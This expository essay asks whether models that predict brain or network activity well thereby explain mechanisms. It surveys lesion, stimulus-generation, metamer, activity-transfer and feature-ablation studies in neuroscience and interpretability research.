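Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models share the brain's mechanism, and 18 of those score highly. If 48 of the other 80 also score highly, a high-scoring model has only a 27 percent chance of sharing the mechanism. If only 8 of the other 80 score highly, the chance is 69 percent. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones, but they illustrate why experiments that make wrong models fail are more useful than small improvements to the top score.

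Prediction and explanation can also require different modeling choices. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against using models optimized for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering this difference. Such models are often deliberately biased to keep them from fitting noise. In the ridge regression example, a small penalty improved predictions on new images by shrinking the weights, but this gave no reason to think the smaller weights were closer to the neuron's real connections.

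### Predictions that hold up under intervention

Another objection to the conclusion is that explanation is itself a kind of prediction. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman discusses this view in *Trading places*, his 2026 essay for The Transmitter. He says that current work in statistics and machine learning treats causal explanation as invariant prediction, meaning prediction that stays accurate when someone intervenes on the system.

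His example is L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. It can also cause headaches, so an algorithm might predict from a patient's headaches that the symptoms will improve. If a doctor then treats the headaches with a painkiller without changing dopamine levels, the symptoms should stay improved, and the algorithm's prediction will fail, while a prediction based on dopamine would still be correct.

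If this view is right, the argument needs a small correction, because only prediction under the conditions in which the data were collected fails to explain. Brain-Score's tests on held-out images involve this kind of prediction, since nobody changes anything in the brain or the network between fitting and testing.

But Gershman says that even if invariance is necessary for a causal relation, it does not reveal the mechanism. In his view, finding the mechanism requires measuring and manipulating the system's component processes. For example, a driver can predict a car's speed from the position of the accelerator pedal, and the prediction still holds when the driver presses the pedal harder. The driver has found a cause of the speed but may know nothing about the engine. Chirimuuta makes a similar point about networks that correctly predict a neuron's response to a changed image. They show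 that the response depends on the image, but not the process by which the image produces the response.

Van Bree makes a related point with the same car's speedometer. Its pointer's position predicts the speed almost perfectly, but the pointer does nothing to move the car. He therefore recommends testing predictions that rely only on the parts in the proposed mechanism. Researchers who understand how those parts interact should be able to predict how changing one of them will change the outcome.

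Even this standard is hard to meet in a large system. Gershman cites results showing that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Ten neurons have 1,023 subsets that an experimenter could silence, and 100 neurons have about 10³⁰. He also warns of localization illusions, in which researchers intervene on a network and wrongly attribute a function to one part of it.

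### A chip whose workings are known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the 3,510-transistor chip in the Apple I and an early Atari game console. They treated its transistors as neurons and three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviors. They could record every transistor at every moment without noise.

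They first tried lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two. No transistor is specific to a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that a particular game may happen to need. But a neuroscientist might conclude from the lesion results that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

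They then applied several methods that neuroscientists use on recordings and wiring diagrams.

| Method | What it returned | How that relates to the real chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by location and connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The groups do not reveal what the circuits compute |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel shown | Those examined do not directly control brightness |
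| Correlations between pairs | Mostly weak correlations | The transistors still work together closely |
| Average activity of a region | Rhythms with a spectrum like that of brain recordings | The spectrum says little about the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | Some real influences, but also some missing ones | In *Pitfall*, it missed the effect of the accumulator on the registers |
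| Reducing the activity to a few dimensions | Patterns that follow the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they do not show how the chip calculates |

The registers are small stores for numbers, and the accumulator holds the results of arithmetic. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's activity. It therefore infers causes from prediction alone, and its mixed results show that this is risky.

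The lesions are a harder case for the view that explanation is invariant prediction. "Without this transistor, *Donkey Kong* will not start" is a prediction about an intervention that would come true every time. The mistake is to infer the transistor's function from the effect of removing it.

The simulation raises a problem for the first premise. It represents every transistor and connection, so it meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement about as fully as any model could, and it predicts the chip's activity perfectly. Yet someone who had only the simulation would not know that one group of transistors adds numbers and another decodes instructions. According to Colaço and colleagues, some philosophers, including Kaplan and Craver in later work, accept that a model can explain something that people barely understand. Others will say that an explanation has to describe the parts at a level that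 shows their functions, as the division into adders, registers and decoders does.

A microprocessor differs from a brain in that engineers designed it with little redundancy and the same hardware runs any program, so asking which transistors are responsible for *Donkey Kong* may be a bad question. An experimenter who suspected that the chip could add might have compared short programs that differed only in whether they added two numbers, then disabled the transistors whose activity changed. That experiment would have been more likely to find the adder, but it depends on a hypothesis about the chip's operations that none of the methods in the table had produced.

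## What intervention adds to prediction

Most of the scores described so far come from recording a system without disturbing it. An experimenter can learn more by using the model to choose new stimuli, or by changing activity inside the system and observing the effect on its behavior.

### Images that drive chosen neurons

In a 2019 experiment, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network to control neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the ventral visual stream. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reuses their data and describes the procedure. Three macaques first saw 640 grayscale images, each showing an object on a natural background. The researchers used AlexNet's activations to build a model that predicted the firing rate at each recording site. An algorithm then generated new images for which the model predicted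 the desired activity. The goal was either to push the firing rate at one site as high as possible or to activate one site while keeping all the others at baseline.

The new images drove most sites beyond their naturally occurring firing rates. Attempts to activate one site alone only partly succeeded when several sites responded to overlapping regions of the visual field.

Generating images to drive a neuron is a harder test of a model than predicting responses to held-out photographs. The generated images look unlike those used to fit the model, so the model has to extrapolate. Searching for the highest predicted response also tends to find images whose effect the model overestimates, so a poor model would often produce images that fail to drive the neuron.

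*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes such experiments as a way to move from correlations to causal evidence. They test the image's causal effect on the neuron's response, but leave open how the brain produces that response, as Chirimuuta argued about predictions for changed images.

A model can even succeed at control while relying on the wrong features. Suppose two neighboring pixels are always equally bright in photographs, and a neuron's response is twice the brightness of the left pixel, while a network unit adds the brightness of both.

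| Image | Left pixel | Right pixel | Neuron | Network unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Photograph 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Image generated to drive the neuron | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Image that matches photograph 2 for the unit | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The unit predicts the neuron's response to every photograph perfectly, and the image that maximizes the unit's output also drives the neuron far beyond its usual range. Only the last image reveals the mistake. The unit responds equally to that image and to photograph 2, but the neuron responds twice as strongly to the last image.

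The mistake would not matter for some purposes. One of the researchers told MIT News that the models were already useful for controlling neurons, whether or not anyone understood how they worked.

### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to people. Five participants read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used ridge regression to predict the average response of the left-hemisphere language network from one layer of GPT2-XL. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38 on held-out sentences, against an estimated noise ceiling of 0.56.

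They used this encoding model to search about 1.8 million sentences and selected 250 that it predicted would evoke a strong response and 250 that it predicted would evoke a weak one. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was in the first group, and "We were sitting on the couch" was in the second. Three new participants read these sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. On average, the first group evoked 85.7 percent more activity than the original sentences, and the second group evoked 97.5 percent less. When four other people read each kind of sentence in separate blocks, the effects went in the same direction but were smaller, at 12.9 percent more and 56.6 percent less.

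The original score had not shown that the model would work for other people or for such odd sentences. The model was much better at shifting the average response to 250 sentences than at predicting the response to any one of them. In the new participants, its predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the responses to the 1,000 ordinary sentences, although Tuckute and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would have reached only 0.39.

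The model's ability to extrapolate was also limited. When the researchers used it to rewrite random sentences instead of searching for existing ones, the rewritten sentences could raise activity by 57 percent but failed to lower it. The researchers suspect that many of these sentences were little more than lists of words, which the model had never encountered during fitting.

Tuckute and colleagues also had thousands of people rate the experiment's sentences on ten properties, such as how grammatical they were and how easy to picture. The language network responded most strongly to sentences in the middle of the range for grammaticality and plausibility, and less to both very odd and very ordinary ones. Few experimenters would have thought to write the sentences that revealed this pattern. The researchers suggest that a sentence has to be enough like normal language to engage the network,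 and that beyond this point, harder sentences evoke more activity.

These results don't show that GPT2-XL and the brain perform the same computations. An encoding model based on BERT, a network that uses the words on both sides of each word, also predicted the original responses well, so it might have selected equally effective sentences. Tuckute and colleagues say that the method requires a language model and the brain to have similar representations but not similar implementations.

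### Stimuli that match only for the network

Experiments with generated stimuli can also test which changes to a stimulus have little effect on a system's response. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers took the image that excited each neuron most and generated variants designed to still excite it strongly. They also made control images by changing the best image in random directions. These controls were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the variants, yet evoked only 55 percent as much activity. So the variants worked because they captured specific changes that the neurons tolerate, not merely because they resembled the best image.

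Networks trained to recognize objects do much worse on a related test that uses metamers. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same color. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for artificial networks by gradually altering random noise until its activations at a chosen stage of the network nearly matched those of a natural image. In a network that processes its input in one direction, all later stages then match too, so the network gives both images the same label.

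If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should recognize the metamer as the same kind of object as the original. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. Those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people classified them correctly at close to the chance rate of about 6 percent. The first five networks tested included those ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark of neural prediction.

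The same thing happened with networks trained on larger sets of images, networks trained without labels, and two networks that recognize spoken words. Training a network to rely less on texture did not make its metamers more recognizable, so the texture bias that Bowers and colleagues emphasized cannot be the whole explanation. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, did make metamers more recognizable, but people still often failed to recognize those from late stages.

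Measuring neural predictivity may not have revealed the problem because the properties a network uses and those a person uses usually occur together in natural images, as they do in the photographs in the two-pixel example. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network made its metamers more recognizable without improving its predictions of brain activity. One version of AlexNet began with filters and noise modeled on the primary visual cortex, yet people found its metamers harder to recognize than those of a version that filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its activations.

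Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people could not recognize. Each network therefore seems to be insensitive to some differences particular to it, beyond those that are irrelevant to the task. This limits how far a shared task can explain the resemblance between networks and brains.

The test measures people's judgments, so it does not show where in the brain the difference arises. A claim that a network and a person recognize objects by the same mechanism covers unusual images too, and the metamers are strong evidence against it for the late stages of these networks. Critics could object that people never encounter such images outside a laboratory, which would be a good objection if the aim were only to predict responses to photographs. Passing the test would not establish that the mechanism is the same, since a network could ignore the same differences as people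 but process the rest of the image differently.

### Transferring activity between networks

With artificial networks, researchers can change the activity itself. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, transfers activity from one network to another and checks whether the receiving network behaves as it should. The method learns a rotation and an overall scale for each network, chosen so that the information that matters for behavior falls in one set of dimensions and everything else falls in the rest. It then replaces the first set in the target network with the corresponding values from the source:

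new activity = Qₜ⁻¹[(I − D)Qₜhₜ + DQₛhₛ]

Here hₜ and hₛ are the activity patterns of the target and the source, and Qₜ and Qₛ are the learned transformations. D keeps the dimensions that matter, I − D keeps the others, and Qₜ⁻¹ turns the result back into an activity pattern for the target.

Suppose the networks have to count, and after transformation the target's pattern is (7, 3) and the source's is (4, 2). The first number stands for the count and the second has no effect on behavior. The intervention replaces the target's 7 with the source's 4, so the target's pattern becomes (4, 3). If the two networks represent counts in the same way, the target should act as if it had counted to four. Grant tests transfers in both directions, as well as within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

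The networks in the main experiments saw between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Grant compared recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one step to the next, with small transformers. Their hidden activity appeared fairly similar under CKA and RSA, but transfers between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that the transformers recompute the count at each step by looking back at the sequence, so changing their activity at one step does not carry a new count forward as it does in a recurrent network. CKA and RSA did not detect this difference in how the networks use their activity.

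Scores can also be too low. The input layers of separately trained recurrent networks had rather low RSA similarity scores, but activity transferred between them successfully. The low scores were partly due to rank correlation, since the RSA score was close to its maximum with Pearson correlation.

A simpler method, model stitching, learns a map from a layer in one network to a layer in another and runs the second network from there. In Grant's experiments, it worked almost perfectly even when the map could pass on only two dimensions. But stitching replaces the whole pattern in the receiving network and can draw on information that the first network never uses, so a successful stitch does not show that the two networks do the task the same way. Grant's method is stricter, though the dimensions it transfers may still contain irrelevant information.

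Grant also tried the method on copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had been trained further to produce either toxic or nontoxic text. Activity transferred better between two toxic copies than between a toxic and a nontoxic one. But two nontoxic copies did not match each other significantly better than they matched toxic ones, so the experiment is only preliminary evidence that such comparisons could help detect a harmful model.

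Applying the method to brains is difficult because researchers can rarely insert activity into them. Grant proposes a variant that needs only recordings, not interventions, in one of the two systems. If a transfer should change a count from seven to four, the transformation is trained to produce activity similar to a pattern recorded when that system had counted four. The variant outperformed stitching when Grant treated one of two artificial networks as a brain. Confirming that it works in a real brain would still require stimulating neurons.

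### A wrong map that leaves CKA unchanged

Researchers who say that two networks are similar may have a particular map between them in mind. CKA cannot test that map, because it is computed from the two response matrices alone. For example, suppose two identical layers each have one unit for whether a stimulus is an animal and another for whether it is large. The correct map connects each unit to its counterpart, while a map that also rotates the activity by 90 degrees connects the animal unit to the size unit. The CKA between the layers is 1 whichever map is used. But if an intervention makes one network treat a key as an animal, transferring that intervention to the other network through the wrong map would make it treat the key as large.

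*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this with four pairs of layers from Pythia language models. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map and made a small change to the first model's activity at one position in a text. They passed the change through the map, added the result to the second model's activity and compared how the two models' next-word predictions changed. The table gives median results for the fitted map and three controls.

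| Map | Variance explained on held-out text | CKA | Correlation between effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Map to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rotated map's unchanged CKA follows from the formula, so it is more a warning about how people interpret CKA than a discovery about these models. Ordinary prediction also detected the rotation, since a negative value means that the map predicted worse than a constant. The map fitted on disjoint text is a stronger argument for intervention. It preserved the models' general geometry but not the content of the input, and it still explained 65 percent of the variance, yet changes passed through it had unrelated effects on the two models.

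The researchers found much the same with models of protein sequences. But the method needs two models with comparable outputs, so it could not directly compare a language model with a brain area, or even with a chemistry model that uses a different vocabulary.

### When two networks share an explanation

Transferring activity between two networks can show that they use information in compatible ways, but a mechanistic interpretation also describes the steps they carry out. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether researchers can tell that two networks follow the same steps without first working out what those steps are. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

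Nobody can list every such network, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They use interventions to find the components that a model does not need for the task, then alter those components to make new versions of the model. Next, they check whether two versions of the first model are more alike than a version of the first and a version of the second. If the models share an interpretation, this should be true only about half the time. Let p₁ be the proportion of comparisons in which it is true, and p₂ the proportion when the models swap roles. Their score is

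congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

It is 1 if both proportions are 0.5. It is 0 if versions of the same model are always more alike.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sorted the list and two counted its entries. Versions of the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

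Another test compared language models on sentences about who receives an object. Earlier circuit studies had found one method in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could interpret a small model and apply that interpretation to a larger one in the same family.

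The accompanying theorems show when representational similarity is informative. Let d be the distance between the models' representations, measured by how poorly a linear map converts each into the other. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the largest distances between two implementations of each interpretation. Under certain assumptions, the distance between the interpretations is at most

κ₁ + κ₂ + d + δ + 2ω

and at least

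(d − δ) / (L + 1)

Here δ combines the errors in the representations with any difference between the models' outputs, ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its representation, and L measures how sharply the representation can change when the circuit changes slightly.

Suppose d and δ are both 0.1 and ω is zero. Two detailed interpretations, with κ₁ and κ₂ of 0.05, can then be at most 0.3 apart. Two vague ones, with κ₁ and κ₂ of 1, can be up to 2.2 apart, so the same similarity is only weak evidence that they agree. A large difference in representation is informative in either case. If d is 0.9 and L is 1, the interpretations must be at least 0.4 apart.

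The theorems thus justify using similarity scores to compare mechanisms, but only under demanding conditions. The representations must preserve whatever distinguishes one circuit from another. Researchers must also intervene on a model to find which components it uses before they can generate the versions to compare.

### A sentence as an encoding model

Interpretability researchers also use prediction to judge explanations of single units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with the unit's activation at each word fragment, and it might write that the unit responds to years. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and asked it to estimate the unit's activations on other passages. They based each explanation's score on the correlation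 between the estimated and real activations.

This is an encoding model that uses a one-sentence explanation as its feature space. The stimulus is text, and GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict an activation for each word. The researchers test these predictions on passages that were not used to write the explanation, and they have no noise ceiling to estimate.

The invented example below tests the explanation "responds to years" on six words.

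| | born | in | 1968 | near | Paris | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.97, mostly because both rows peak at "1968". The explanation doesn't account for the weaker response to "in", but this hardly affects the score.

Most of the real explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 units, or about 0.3 percent, had one that scored at least 0.8.

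Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first checked whether each unit became active for all the texts that fit its explanation and for no others. They then intervened on the units to test whether the units affected the model's behavior as the explanations implied. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

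An explanation can correctly describe when a unit is active even if changing that unit has little effect, because many other units may carry the same information. Huang, Geiger and colleagues questioned whether single units are the right level of analysis, and many researchers have since turned to features found by sparse autoencoders.

Scoring an explanation by estimating the feature's activation on every word fragment takes a lot of computation. A common alternative is to give a language model the explanation and a mixture of passages, and ask it which ones activate the feature, but this still tests only whether the explanation predicts activity. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI used this approach in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They also proposed a score based on intervention, which measures how well an explanation accounts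 for changes in the output of the model being studied when researchers alter the feature.

### Removing a feature that has a name

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also measured how often a strong association between a feature and a concept corresponds to an effect on the model. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers of each of two Pythia models. They defined each feature's concept as the next word fragment that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. In each layer, they selected the 150 features with the strongest associations.

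To test a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activity and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing a feature for a concept should harm predictions of that concept more than other predictions. The test statistic was

S = (increase in error for the concept − increase elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

For example, if the error rises by 0.30 for the concept and 0.10 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.05, S is 4. If it rises by 0.12 for the concept and 0.10 elsewhere, with the same standard error, S is 0.4. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and the error for its concept increased.

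Of the 405 testable features, 45 percent passed, compared with only 0.5 percent of control features that were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with other concepts. A strong association is therefore evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of the features with such an association failed.

Some of these failures may be due to the test. To check the test, the researchers removed directions in the model's activity that should have affected the concept directly. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90 percent of these directions, and 40 percent of the features and none of the controls passed. The check failed in the larger model, where removing the direction in one layer harmed other predictions more than predictions of the concept 93 percent of the time. The results for that model are therefore harder to interpret.

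The researchers also tried the opposite of removing a feature, activating it where it was normally silent. This shifted the prediction toward the associated concept for 65 percent of the features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test. Seventy percent of the features passed at least one of the two tests, although the activation test had no matched controls. Those 100 features may have failed the removal test because other features can take over when one is removed.

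As with the *Donkey Kong* transistors, removing a feature does not show how the model computes it or what later layers do with it.
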